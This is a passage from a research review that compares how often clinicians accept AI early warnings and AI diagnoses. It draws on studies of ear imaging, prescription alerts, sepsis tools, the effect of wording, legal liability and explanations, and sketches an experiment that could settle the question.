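| First diagnosis differed from the model's | 76 of 300 | 187 of 500 | 236 of 500 |
| Model's diagnosis accepted when they differed | 65.8% | 84.0% | 79.7% |
| Errors corrected | 48 | 155 | 181 |
| Correct diagnoses lost | 15 | 11 | 20 |
| Accuracy without the model | 78.7% | 65.0% | 54.4% |
| Accuracy with the model | 89.7% | 93.8% | 86.6% |

In total, the clinicians corrected 384 wrong diagnoses and replaced 46 correct ones with wrong ones. The model probably caused few of these 46 changes, because in 33 of them the clinician's correct first diagnosis had matched the model's. Yi and colleagues attribute these 33 to ordinary inconsistency between two readings three months apart.

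The same inconsistency must have produced some of the apparent acceptances, since a clinician who was guessing could have chosen the model's answer the second time without help. Every clinician also did the unaided reading first, so practice may have contributed to the gains.

The published counts also suggest that clinicians could partly tell the model's correct diagnoses from its wrong ones. When clinicians and the model differed, clinicians accepted between 84% and 87% of its correct diagnoses and between 25% and 33% of its wrong ones. But the model was wrong on only five images, so experiments that deliberately give clinicians wrong diagnoses are a better guide to how often they follow errors.

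Professors had somewhat better reason to resist the model than residents did. The model was wrong in 17% to 20% of its disagreements with professors, compared with 7% to 11% for junior residents. With perfect judgement, professors would have accepted the model's diagnosis about four times in five, but they accepted it only two times in three. When they rejected it, their final diagnosis was right in 11 of 26 cases. With the model's help, they were less accurate than the senior residents. But there were only three professors, so one who rarely accepted the model's diagnosis could account for much of the difference.

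*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* reports similar results for Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. Examiners reached a wrong diagnosis despite a correct AI suggestion in 16% of cases. Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct first decision that the AI supported, while non-experts were more likely to correct a wrong first decision after a correct AI suggestion.

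### Prescriptions in Taiwan and lung scans in the United States

In routine care, models often offer diagnoses as part of another task. MedGuard, a machine-learning system at a hospital in Taichung, Taiwan, checks outpatient prescriptions for drugs that no diagnosis in the patient's record explains. When it finds one, it alerts the doctor and proposes diagnoses that would fit the drug. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) followed 44 doctors through 2023. Some of the researchers were affiliated with the company that makes MedGuard.

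The system raised alerts on 10,006 of 438,558 prescriptions (2.28%). Doctors accepted at least one proposed diagnosis in 56.55% of those alerts, and they accepted 46.42% of the proposed diagnoses overall.

Doctors who accepted a proposal usually didn't have to change their minds, because they had already chosen the drug and presumably knew what it was for. For example, if a doctor prescribed amlodipine, a blood pressure drug, but forgot to record high blood pressure, MedGuard proposed adding that diagnosis. Doctors accepted 92 of 146 proposals of this kind. The record became more complete, but the patient's treatment need not have changed. Liu and colleagues count both added diagnoses and altered prescriptions as changes and do not report how many prescriptions doctors altered. They also had no comparison group and no data on patients' health.

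Acceptance of MedGuard's suggested diagnoses ranged from 96.59% in ophthalmology to zero in rheumatology and surgery. Eye drugs tend to have one obvious purpose. But rheumatologists often prescribe omeprazole to protect the stomach from steroids, and MedGuard suggested acid reflux or an ulcer. Surgeons prescribed colchicine for inflammation after operations, and MedGuard suggested gout. MedGuard had inferred these diagnoses from how doctors generally use each drug, so the doctors were right to reject them because they knew why they had prescribed it to this patient.

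*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) examines a more conventional diagnostic tool, which looks for blood clots in the lungs on CT scans and moves suspicious scans to the top of the queue. A large US hospital system began introducing the tool in 2019, and the paper covers about 63,000 scans from after its introduction. In their reports, radiologists agreed with the tool on 84% of the scans where it flagged a clot and 97% of those where it found none.

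These figures measure agreement, which is not necessarily acceptance. Nobody recorded what the radiologists thought before they saw the AI's result, and many would have reached the same diagnosis without it. Only about one scan in ten shows a clot, so even a radiologist who ignored the tool would match most of its negative results. The 97% is therefore compatible with the Danish finding that doctors give negative AI results too little weight. Radiologists diagnosed clots in 10.1% of scans before the tool arrived and 10.3% afterwards, so they either rarely changed their minds or did so about equally often in each direction. The typical radiologist moved the cursor over the tool's key image for only about a third of the scans it flagged.

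### Why the rates differ so much

Much of the difference comes from which cases researchers count. Yi and colleagues' 79% covers only cases in which the clinician first disagreed with the model. If they had counted all 1,300 readings, including those where the clinician agreed from the start, the rate would have been about 89%. The lung scan figures include every case, and the easy agreements can't be removed because no first diagnosis exists. Huang and colleagues measured how far each estimate moved rather than an acceptance rate. This can reveal partial acceptance that a yes-or-no count would miss.

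The model's accuracy also matters. Danish physicians knew that their AI tool would wrongly flag 40% of uninfected patients, so even a perfect reasoner would often have kept their first opinion. The ear model was right 95% of the time, while the residents were right only 54% to 65% of the time on their own, so deferring to it was usually sensible. Because of this difference, the Danish figures aren't directly comparable with those from Seoul. It doesn't explain the Danish result, though, because both labels in that experiment carried the same accuracy.

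Images and records also give clinicians different ways to check an output. An ear specialist who sees the model's answer can look at the eardrum again. Danish physicians could not see the patient histories behind the AI's prediction, and the tool gave no reasons for it. Doctors using MedGuard had more information than the system about why the patient was taking the drug.

Harder diagnoses may lower acceptance too. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) tested a language-model system on cases that included rare diseases. Individual physicians corrected 35% to 47% of their initial errors, compared with 82% for clinicians in the ear study.

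Expertise has a less consistent effect than the ear study suggests. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found no clear relationship between years of experience and agreement with the AI, but they did find large differences between individuals, with some radiologists rejecting half of the tool's positive flags and others almost none. Agreement may depend less on seniority than on how a clinician's skill compares with the model's on a particular task and how confident they are in their own reading.

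Written cases differ from live care in what is at stake and in how long the clinician has known the tool. The Danish vignettes reflected real practice to some extent, since physicians who prescribed more antibiotics in them tended to work in clinics that prescribed more to real patients. But the physicians encountered the AI tool only once and never learned whether it had been right. Radiologists in the US hospital system rejected 30% of positive flags in the first year and about 12% by the second. They may have learned that the tool was accurate, or started checking it less carefully.

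Acceptance can also fall as clinicians become familiar with a system. MedGuard's acceptance rate fell from 72% to 51% over its first year. Liu and colleagues suggest that doctors learned to record the obvious diagnoses themselves, so the ones the system still proposed were more doubtful. New departments also joined during the year, so some of the fall may be due to a change in who was using it.

MedGuard flagged a gap in the record, and the lung scan tool usually gave its result while the radiologist was still reading the scan, and neither of these live systems explicitly contradicted a clinician's diagnosis. AI Consult's red alerts in Kenya do challenge the clinician, so adherence to them is a harder test of whether clinicians accept correction from a model.

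## Has anyone compared the two directly?

No published study appears to have measured how often the same clinicians accept AI early warnings and equally accurate AI diagnoses for comparable patients. A few experiments come close by comparing a vaguer output with a more specific one, and in some surveys, one group of clinicians answers questions about both kinds of tool. Comparing acceptance rates from separate studies also has some appeal, because many of those rates come from real wards and thousands of patients.

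### Lining up rates from separate studies

The published rates can support either answer. Clinicians using TREWS evaluated 89% of its warnings, which is higher than the 79% of disputed diagnoses that clinicians accepted in the ear study. But they confirmed only 38% of the warnings they evaluated, which is far lower than 79%. These figures measure different levels of acceptance, and their denominators differ because the TREWS alerts included patients whose doctors already suspected sepsis.

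A difference in accuracy alone can produce a large gap in acceptance. Suppose two equally skilled doctors each confirm an output if the condition is more likely than not after a quick bedside check. The check is positive in 80% of ill patients and negative in 80% of the rest. The first doctor receives 100 warnings with a positive predictive value of 25%, so 25 of the patients are ill. The check is positive for 20 of them and for 15 of the 75 others, and the doctor confirms those 35 warnings. The second doctor receives 100 diagnoses with a positive predictive value of 90%. Even among the 26 patients with a negative check, 18 are ill, so this doctor confirms all 100 diagnoses.

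| | 100 warnings, 25 correct | 100 diagnoses, 90 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of illness after a positive check | 57% | 97% |
| Chance of illness after a negative check | 8% | 69% |
| Outputs the doctor confirms | 35 | 100 |
| Outputs the doctor follows with a blood test | 100 | 100 |

The last row shows how the burden of acting affects the gap. If a blood test is worth doing whenever the chance of illness is above 5%, both doctors order one for every patient, and the gap disappears. Neither doctor has a preference between warnings and diagnoses.

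Clinicians' prior suspicions also distort acceptance rates. *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (2023) reports interviews with six US clinicians who had used the Epic sepsis module. One emergency physician said its alerts usually came three to four hours after staff had recognised sepsis. Hospital rules still required a response, and one option was to say that treatment had already begun. A study using click logs could count that response as agreement, even though the alert had not changed anyone's mind.

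Clinicians accept the same tool's advice more often for some patients than for others. *Decision effect of a deep-learning model* tested software that advises whether a child with a head injury needs a CT scan. Clinicians were more likely to accept its advice if they had first decided against a scan (odds ratio 2.7) or if a standard clinical rule put the child at high risk, though the second odds ratio could be anywhere from 1.6 to more than 470. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* cites earlier evidence that clinicians accept more alerts for patients who are over 65, take at least five drugs or have at least five chronic conditions. A warning system on a geriatric ward might therefore be accepted more often than a diagnostic tool in a student clinic because of the patients rather than the type of output.

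Separating correct outputs from wrong ones makes the acceptance rates look closer, but it doesn't remove the effect of accuracy. With TREWS, the rates were 71% for correct outputs and 25% for wrong ones. In the ear study, they were roughly 85% and 25% to 33%. Doctors can reasonably give more benefit of the doubt to a system that is usually right. In the example above, the first doctor confirms 80% of correct warnings and 20% of wrong ones, while the second confirms every diagnosis, right or wrong.

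Collecting more studies would help only if the differences between warnings and diagnoses cancelled out across them, and they probably don't. Warnings tend to come earlier, be wrong more often and require less demanding responses. More studies with those same differences would make the estimate more precise, but they wouldn't show whether clinicians respond to the type of output or to these other differences.

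### Experiments with vaguer and more specific outputs

The closest study to a direct comparison comes from dermatology. In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) asked 302 people from 41 countries, more than half of them board-certified dermatologists, to diagnose images of pigmented skin lesions. Participants diagnosed each image first unaided and then with one form of help. One form gave a probability for each of seven diagnoses, and another gave only the probability that the lesion was malignant. The same neural network produced both.

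The named diagnoses raised participants' accuracy from 63.6% to 77.0%, while the malignancy figure did not improve it. The task favored the diagnoses, because participants had to choose among the seven conditions, several of which are malignant. A participant who learns that a lesion is 84% likely to be malignant still has to work out whether it is a melanoma or another cancer. Tschandl and colleagues suggest that the single probability might suit a simpler decision, such as whether to take a biopsy. The malignancy figure also described the lesion as it was that day, so it was more a vague diagnosis than a warning about what might happen.

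*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 35 clinicians from six health systems on 12 simulated cases of injured children, with limited time for each. Every clinician worked through some cases without AI, some with an AI display that organised the patient's information, and some with that display plus a recommendation about blood transfusion or brain surgery. Some recommendations were deliberately wrong. Clinicians made more correct decisions with the display and recommendations than without AI, while the display alone brought no significant improvement. However, the two AI versions did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment can't establish that adding recommendations works better than showing the information alone.

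*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment with 228 US critical care physicians. Each physician chose fluids and blood-pressure drugs for up to six difficult sepsis cases. The researchers randomly assigned the physicians to see one recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or a list of options to avoid. Each physician also handled one case without AI.

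| | One recommended treatment | Options to consider |
|---|---|---|
| Chose a treatment the AI would have mentioned, without seeing its advice | 8.0% | 15.6% |
| Chose a treatment the AI mentioned, after seeing its advice | 26.8% | 38.5% |
| Made an optimal decision with the advice | 56.3% | 47.9% |

Physicians chose a treatment from the list more often than they chose the single recommendation, partly because a choice is more likely to match one of two or three options by chance. Their decisions were no better with the list, and possibly worse, though the difference in how often they were optimal could be due to chance (p = 0.14). Physicians who saw only options to avoid made optimal decisions 42.9% of the time, significantly less often than those with a single recommendation.

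All three experiments compared forms of diagnosis, information or treatment advice, and none included a true early warning. The vaguer output did not lead to clearly better decisions in any of them, which weakens the argument that warnings help clinicians decide better by leaving more of the conclusion to them.

### Marking a polyp and naming it

Colonoscopy is well suited to this comparison because endoscopists can use two kinds of AI during the same procedure. Detection software marks a spot that may be a polyp, a small growth on the lining of the bowel. Classification software classifies the polyp as either an adenoma, which can become cancerous, or a harmless hyperplastic polyp. A detection mark resembles a warning because it prompts the endoscopist to look again and leaves the diagnosis open, but it points to a possible polyp in the bowel now rather than predicting a future one.

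*Risk Perception, Acceptance, and Trust of Using AI in Gastroenterology Practice* (Goh, Chia and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 165 gastroenterologists and surgeons in the Asia-Pacific region. Of these, 83% accepted AI for detection and 79% accepted it for classification, while 85% trusted each. The survey also covered a third tool, which guided polyp removal. The difference in acceptance between detection and classification was not statistically significant after correction for comparing all three pairs of tools.

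The survey measured "acceptance" by asking whether an algorithm could sometimes perform the task better than humans, which a doctor could believe without following an algorithm's advice. The "trust" item, "I am ready to try the method myself", comes closer to acceptance at work, and on that item the two tools scored the same. Respondents also read descriptions in which both tools had been right. A false detection mark makes the endoscopist look again, while a wrong classification could lead them to leave an adenoma in place, so endoscopists might well treat the two tools differently once errors were possible.

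The survey recorded no procedures, so it can't show how often endoscopists follow either kind of software, or how many more adenomas they find or correctly identify with it. A study that logged both kinds of software during the same colonoscopies would be valuable, because the doctor, patient and camera would be the same.

### Clinicians who want both

Interviews suggest that many clinicians don't see warnings and diagnoses as alternatives. For *Clinicians’ perspectives on the design of early warning systems*, researchers interviewed 22 clinicians from Australian hospitals between January and June 2025. They asked about warning systems that would make several predictions at once, such as the overall risk of deterioration, the organ likely to fail and the probable cause. Participants found their existing systems distracting and sometimes unsafe. They wanted the extra predictions presented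 in layers, to help them reason about a patient and decide whom to see first.

This is hard to reconcile with the advice from the Brisbane interviews that warnings should leave out possible diagnoses until someone has examined the patient. A system might satisfy both by showing only the warning at first and giving the likely cause on request. But the 22 clinicians were describing systems they had imagined, and people who ask for more information in an interview may ignore it during a night shift.

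One intensive care doctor in *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems* (2024) was "really uncomfortable being recommended an action by the system", while another liked the idea of a flag that named the organ systems holding back a patient's recovery. These two doctors seemed to find it more acceptable for AI to name the problem than to prescribe the response, which is a different distinction from the one between warnings and diagnoses.

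The Epic module's output was nominally a risk score, but its users experienced it as a verdict that competed with their own, and all six ignored it. One said that a score of 10% or 90% might not change the decision, whereas a prompt to think about sepsis would at least make them think about it. A comparison that relied on developers' labels could therefore put such an output in the wrong category.

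*Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 57 emergency and intensive care clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. Of these, 75% said they would trust AI recommendations for a stable ward patient, compared with 47% for a deteriorating one and 44% each for critically ill patients and emergency patients without a diagnosis. Because early warnings often concern patients who still look stable, readers might easily infer that clinicians would trust warnings more than diagnoses.

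That inference is weak because the survey varied how ill the patient was but did not specify the type of output. A diagnostic tool can also serve stable patients, for instance by reading a routine scan. A warning means that an apparently stable patient may be about to deteriorate, which could put the case in the group where trust is lower.

The same clinicians chose as many AI applications as they wanted from a list. Image interpretation, which is mostly diagnostic, got 37 votes, sepsis prediction got 28, and deterioration prediction got 26. If anything, this counts against the hypothesis. But intensive care staff may want help with images because reading them is outside their specialty, and staff who want a tool may not accept its output. Darla and colleagues caution that the alert designs clinicians prefer may not be the ones that work best.

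### Surveys of patients, real and imagined

Two other recent surveys do not answer the question because of who responded and in what role. *Routine Generative AI Use and Acceptance of Medical AI* (Mitsuhashi, 2026) surveyed 100 health workers in Japan, of whom 77 found AI interpretation of scans acceptable and 79 found AI risk prediction acceptable. But the question began "If you were a patient", and the risk prediction was a smartwatch alert sent to the patient or family, so the health workers were judging care they might receive. The difference of two people out of 100 is also too small to interpret.

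In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, Schaffernak (2026) randomised the type of AI support in an invented eye consultation. In some versions, the software only highlighted features in images of the retina. In others, it also suggested a diagnosis to the doctor. The participants, 489 members of the German public, imagined themselves as the patient and rated their trust in the resulting decision. Trust averaged 5.37 out of 7 with highlighting alone and 5.00 with a suggested diagnosis. In a second experiment with 570 people, trust was no lower with a suggested diagnosis if the doctor had assessed the images before seeing the AI's output.

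Patients' trust matters too, but it doesn't measure clinicians' acceptance. A patient may worry that the software will sway the doctor, while the doctor has to decide whether the software is right about this patient. Highlighting part of an image also differs from giving an early warning.

### An experiment that would settle it

A decisive experiment would show clinicians the same cases and randomise only the wording of the output. Each clinician would see a warning that the patient is at high risk of sepsis in a random half of the cases, and a statement that the patient has sepsis in the rest. Because every clinician would see both wordings, a few habitual sceptics could not end up concentrated in one group, although some participants may guess what the researchers are testing.

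The researchers would need to take care to make the warnings and diagnoses equally accurate, because a warning can be right when a diagnosis is wrong. If a patient is well now but develops sepsis tomorrow, a warning today is correct but a diagnosis is premature. The researchers could avoid this by using only patients who already had undiagnosed sepsis and patients who never developed it. Either wording would then be right for the first group and wrong for the second. The researchers would also need to tell participants that both outputs had the same positive predictive value, or participants might assume that the more confident wording came from a better model.

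Before seeing the output, clinicians would estimate the probability of sepsis and choose what to do from a fixed list, such as repeating observations, ordering blood tests or starting antibiotics. After seeing it, they would answer again and say whether they agreed with it. This would separate changes of mind from existing agreement. But Mastrianni and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people accepted less AI advice, whether it was right or wrong, when they had to give their own answer first. Asking only half of the participants for a first answer would show how large that effect is.

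Two more features of Sivaraman and colleagues' experiment are worth copying. Before recruitment began, a panel of five sepsis experts rated every possible treatment for each case, so the researchers could score the quality of each decision rather than only count how often physicians agreed with the AI. They also recorded choices close to the AI's advice, which a yes-or-no measure of agreement would have missed. When the AI's single recommendation was poor, physicians often moved to a neighbouring treatment that was better.

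A direct comparison must include some wrong outputs, perhaps a third of the total, because otherwise a higher acceptance rate could simply reflect credulity. Suppose clinicians accepted 70% of correct warnings and 40% of wrong ones, but 60% of correct diagnoses and 15% of wrong ones. They would accept warnings more often, but they would accept diagnoses more selectively, with a gap of 45 percentage points between correct and wrong outputs, compared with 30 for warnings.

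The experiment would need about 385 independent judgements for each wording to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 60% acceptance. In practice it would need more, because answers from the same clinician are not fully independent and comparing selective acceptance requires a larger sample. A few hundred clinicians with several cases each would be a sensible target. Sivaraman and colleagues recruited nearly 250 clinicians in seven weeks.

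The researchers could also vary how ill the patients look, to separate the effect of wording from that of timing. *Understanding Physician’s Perspectives on AI in Health Care*, a protocol for a study of about 420 US physicians, describes a suitable method. The study randomises each physician separately at three stages of a written case, to vary the clinical risk, the amount of information about the AI and the certainty of its output. Researchers could add the type of output as a fourth factor.

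Written cases leave out interruptions, fatigue and frequent alerts. A hospital that already runs a sepsis model could repeat the test on its wards by randomising the wording of each alert without changing the model or its threshold. It would not need to invent wrong outputs, because some of the model's real alerts would be wrong.

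## What makes a warning easier or harder to accept than a diagnosis?

An early warning should be easier to accept than an AI diagnosis because it leaves the diagnosis to the clinician and often requires only another look at the patient. But if the patient has no symptoms yet, the clinician has little to check the warning against and may not know what to do about it. The clinician may also mistake a correct warning for a false alarm. Researchers have mostly studied these reasons one at a time, often through interviews, which are better suited to learning why clinicians accept an output than how often they do.

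### A "second pair of eyes"

Between October 2018 and April 2019, Henry and colleagues interviewed 13 physicians and seven nurses about TREWS. All worked at one 285-bed community hospital and had used the system for at least six months. Earlier research had suggested two obstacles to acceptance: clinicians might not trust a model they couldn't understand, and they might see a competing diagnosis as a threat to their professional autonomy.

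Neither obstacle was prominent in the interviews. Clinicians described TREWS as a "second pair of eyes" that drew their attention to a patient or a change in the patient's condition. Emergency staff used it to decide whom to see first. Physicians said an alert might make them consider another diagnosis, but they denied that it swayed them. When they disagreed with it, they relied on their own judgement. They seem to have felt secure partly because they thought the software was missing a lot. One emergency physician said the system "can't help you with what it can't see."

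Some clinicians also feared that colleagues would stop assessing patients for themselves. Several thought that regulators might use such systems to standardise care, and that this could lead to overtreatment when a clinician disagreed with an alert, especially if it came before anyone had recognised the illness.

The interviews support the idea that clinicians accept a prompt more easily when they still draw the conclusion themselves. With TREWS, they could confirm sepsis, dismiss the alert, or pause it until they had more information, so they did not have to decide at once. However, the interviewees were comparing TREWS with the hospital's old rule-based alert, not with a diagnostic tool. One physician called the old alert "irritating" because it kept prompting for a repeat blood test even after doctors had said the patient did not have sepsis. Clinicians who disliked TREWS may also have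 been less willing to be interviewed by a research team that included its developers.

### When a risk score feels like a rival

The six clinicians in *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* were much less comfortable with the Epic sepsis module and its risk score. One physician complained that it "tries to just make a decision" and then expected him to do everything sepsis treatment requires. The researchers conclude that the module competed with clinicians by commenting on the final decision, which they considered their own part of the work. Six people are weak evidence for that conclusion, and the two quotations that best support it come from the same physician. The module was also late and often wrong, which would have been reason enough to ignore it.

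The researchers then built a prototype, SepsisLab, to help at an earlier stage of the doctor's reasoning. It shows how the patient's risk may change over the next four hours, with a band for uncertainty, and lists the five missing laboratory tests that would narrow the band most. A doctor can select a test and see how its result might alter the prediction. In a trial on past patients' records, a model without any laboratory results ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 79% of the time. The figure rose to 89% when the model received the 9.6% of results that the software had selected, and to 90% with all the results.

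The same six clinicians each tried SepsisLab for about half an hour, and all liked the suggested tests. "I will order those labs," one physician said. They may have been polite about a prototype that could not yet interrupt their work, and SepsisLab differed from the Epic module in several ways. But they preferred a list of tests to a score, even though the list is more directive. Clinicians who want to make the diagnosis themselves may still welcome specific advice about the next step.

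Further evidence suggests that a warning is harder to accept when it names no action. Health professionals in *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care* valued predictions more when they came with specific interventions. In Hijjawi and Ssentongo's survey of trainees, 20 respondents found the treatment advisor helpful but not the sepsis alert, and five found the alert helpful but not the advisor, although few had ever used the advisor. Designers can add a recommended action to a warning without naming a disease.

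### Flags and recommendations

Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, tested whether the wording of an AI output affects how closely clinicians follow it. They asked 438 clinicians to read eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency. For each call, the clinicians chose whether to send medical help or call the police. They were to call the police only if they thought the man might become violent. One group had no AI advice. Others saw the same model output, worded either as a recommendation to call the police or as a flag for risk of violence.

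A recommendation multiplied the odds that a clinician would call the police by 2.7, and a flag multiplied them by 1.6. The uncertainty ranges overlap, but the difference was much clearer with a second model, which the researchers had deliberately biased to suggest calling the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. That model's recommendations multiplied the odds by 2.8 and made clinicians more likely to call the police for those men, while its flags had no detectable effect.

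If accepting an output means following it, this is evidence against the idea that vaguer outputs are easier to accept. But the flags also left clinicians freer to ignore a bad model. Adam and colleagues suggest clinicians may have noticed that the biased model recommended calling the police implausibly often.

The experiment's implications for diagnoses are less clear. *Owning Decisions*, a philosophical paper on AI decision support, distinguishes systems that describe a situation from those that recommend an action, and counts software that identifies diseases as descriptive. On that view, an AI diagnosis is closer to the flag than to the recommendation, because a doctor told that a patient has sepsis must still decide what to do.

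### What a second look costs

Suppose a doctor believes that missing a case of sepsis is 19 times as bad as ordering a needless blood test. The test is worth doing whenever the chance of sepsis is above 5%, because at 5% there are 19 needless tests for every case that would otherwise be missed. Antibiotics can harm patients and encourage resistant bacteria, so the same doctor might think a missed case is only three times as bad as a needless course. That puts the threshold for antibiotics at 25%. Mrs Novak's estimated chance of sepsis is 14%, so this doctor would order the blood test but not prescribe antibiotics.

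Warnings are therefore easier to accept than diagnoses only when acting on them takes little effort and carries little risk. If a hospital required antibiotics for every patient at 14% risk, its doctors would be right to resist. An intensive care doctor interviewed for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, 2026) made a similar distinction, saying they would trust software to list which patients to see first, but not to choose a drug or its dose.

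### Overruling the software in court

A doctor who wrongly overrules an alert leaves a record of having been warned. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in hypothetical malpractice cases. In one case, a radiologist had missed a brain bleed.

| What the mock jurors learned | Share who sided with the patient |
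|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed the bleed, and how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

A follow-up published in March 2026 suggests that it also matters whether the radiologist reads the scan before seeing the AI's flag. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, the researchers randomly gave 282 mock jurors one of two versions of the brain scan case. Nearly 75% of jurors found a failure in the duty of care when the radiologist read the scan once, with the flag already visible, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the flag. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, argues that such judgements discourage radiologists from disagreeing with AI, which leads to needless tests and anxiety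 for patients.

Two more experiments tested treatment advice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 US adults a case in which a cancer patient was harmed after chemotherapy. The AI had advised either the standard dose or a much higher one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was, from 1 to 7. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with new participants in 2023.

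| AI's advice | Dose the doctor gave | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 |
| Standard | Non-standard | 3.87 | 4.74 |
| Non-standard | Non-standard | 5.09 | 5.16 |
| Non-standard | Standard | 4.55 | 5.03 |

The low ratings in the second row could reflect either the doctor's rejection of the AI's advice or the departure from standard care, because a doctor who rejected standard advice did both. The first and last rows isolate the effect of the AI's advice, since the doctor gave the standard dose in both. Participants found this less reasonable when the AI had advised something else. Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The physicians rated the doctor at 6.03 for accepting standard advice and 5.31 for rejecting it. Their ratings did not clearly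 differ between the two cases in which the doctor gave the standard dose.

In these experiments the AI either reported a finding on a scan or recommended a treatment, so they don't show how jurors would treat a doctor who dismissed an early warning. Information about error rates made jurors more lenient in the brain scan case, so they might also be more forgiving here if they learned that six in seven patients with the same score never developed sepsis. Fear of liability may therefore give clinicians a stronger reason to accept diagnoses than to accept warnings, though nobody has tested this.

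Clinicians may also worry less about liability once they have used a system. *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software* examines software that prioritises chest X-rays in Britain's National Health Service. Liability was the main legal concern before the software's launch. Some radiologists were wary of disagreeing with it at first, but they soon became comfortable overriding it. They pointed out that they could see the patient's history and earlier images, while the software analysed only one X-ray.

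### Waiting until there is something to see

Clinicians who used TREWS also valued being able to check its output. They wanted to examine the patient before acting on an alert, so the developers made TREWS wait for signs of organ dysfunction. Henry and colleagues think the delay "likely contributed" to trust, but this is an inference, because no group of clinicians used a version that fired earlier. The inference fits the later finding that clinicians more often dismissed true alerts for patients with few of the key signs of sepsis.

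The delay left less time for early treatment. Suppose a model can detect sepsis six hours before doctors would treat it unaided, and organ dysfunction appears four hours after detection. An immediate alert could bring treatment forward by six hours, and one delayed until organ dysfunction appears could bring it forward by two. If clinicians act on delayed alerts for 70 of 100 patients, those patients gain 140 hours of earlier treatment in total. Acting on immediate alerts for about 23 of the 100 would gain as much. On these invented numbers, the delay is worthwhile only if clinicians would ignore more than about three-quarters of the immediate alerts. A real calculation would also have to include the extra false alarms and the resulting loss of trust.

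The delay also conflicts with what clinicians say they want. Clinicians who read the sepsis vignettes would have started antibiotics hours before the patient met the standard definition of sepsis, so a system that waits for organ dysfunction may alert them later than they would have liked to act.

There may be ways to let doctors check an early alert without delaying it. SepsisLab suggests tests, so a doctor who can't see anything wrong at the bedside can still order a lactate measurement. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* describes another approach, at a hospital that uses a model called Sepsis Watch. Nurses from the rapid response team, which attends patients who are getting worse, monitor the model's output and give emergency physicians their own assessment, so the physicians can weigh a colleague's judgement as well as a score. But this takes nursing time,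 and interviews can't establish whether physicians act earlier as a result.

### Do explanations help?

If clinicians can't check a warning at the bedside, an explanation of how the model reached it might make up for that. Users of the Epic module complained that they couldn't interpret its score, and one said that even a more accurate model would change nothing without an explanation. Yet the module already listed each factor's contribution to the score, in a part of the screen that only one of the six users knew about. Some of the Danish physicians who ignored their AI tool also mentioned its lack of transparency.

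TREWS users cared less about how the model worked. Most could not say how it differed from a rule-based alert, and some wrongly thought it only checked whether measurements had passed fixed limits. The system marked the most influential measurements with a star, but clinicians had little time to look into these details. They did not think understanding the model's logic in an individual case would change their decisions.

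Rahman and colleagues showed two cases to each of seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units. In both cases, a model had correctly predicted that a patient would deteriorate within about eight hours, but two methods of explaining the prediction gave different reasons or ranked the same reason differently. In one case, only one method identified the vital sign that later set off the hospital's alarm.

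The disagreement didn't bother participants much, because they would have examined the patient anyway. Six of them trusted an accurate prediction more than an accurate explanation. They thought explanations were most useful for junior staff and in complex cases. They preferred trends in breathing or blood pressure to facts such as length of stay, because they couldn't act on those facts.

Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most when a tool is new and less as users gain experience. But none of the participants had used AI decision support at work, so this conclusion rests partly on how they expected to behave. The researchers also showed them only correct predictions, so the study could not test whether explanations help users spot wrong ones, which might be their most valuable use.

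### How a correct warning comes to look false

In both sets of interviews, clinicians said they came to trust a system by seeing how its outputs turned out. With early warnings, this can mislead them, because preventing the predicted illness makes a correct warning look like a false alarm. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, of whom 25 would develop sepsis if nobody intervened. If doctors prevent ten of those cases by treating the infections promptly, they see 15 cases of sepsis and 85 apparent false alarms, so the positive predictive value seems to be 15% instead of 25%. Diagnoses suffer less from this problem, because treating a blood clot does not remove it from the scan that showed it.

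It is easier to tell whether a warning was correct if the clinician dismissed it, because no one's response to it has changed the outcome. When Henry and colleagues asked clinicians what would convince them to act before symptoms appeared, some said they would need to see patients develop sepsis after someone had dismissed the alert. Others asked for evidence from clinical trials. Before launch, a hospital can also run the model without showing its alerts, then show staff what happened to the patients it would have flagged.

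## What does alert fatigue do to acceptance?

Clinicians who remember a run of false alarms may respond less to the next alert, even if it is right. They can also respond less because they receive too many alerts, see the same alert repeatedly for one patient, or find that most alerts are wrong. These causes often occur together but need different remedies. For example, muting repeated alerts does not make a model's first alert more accurate.

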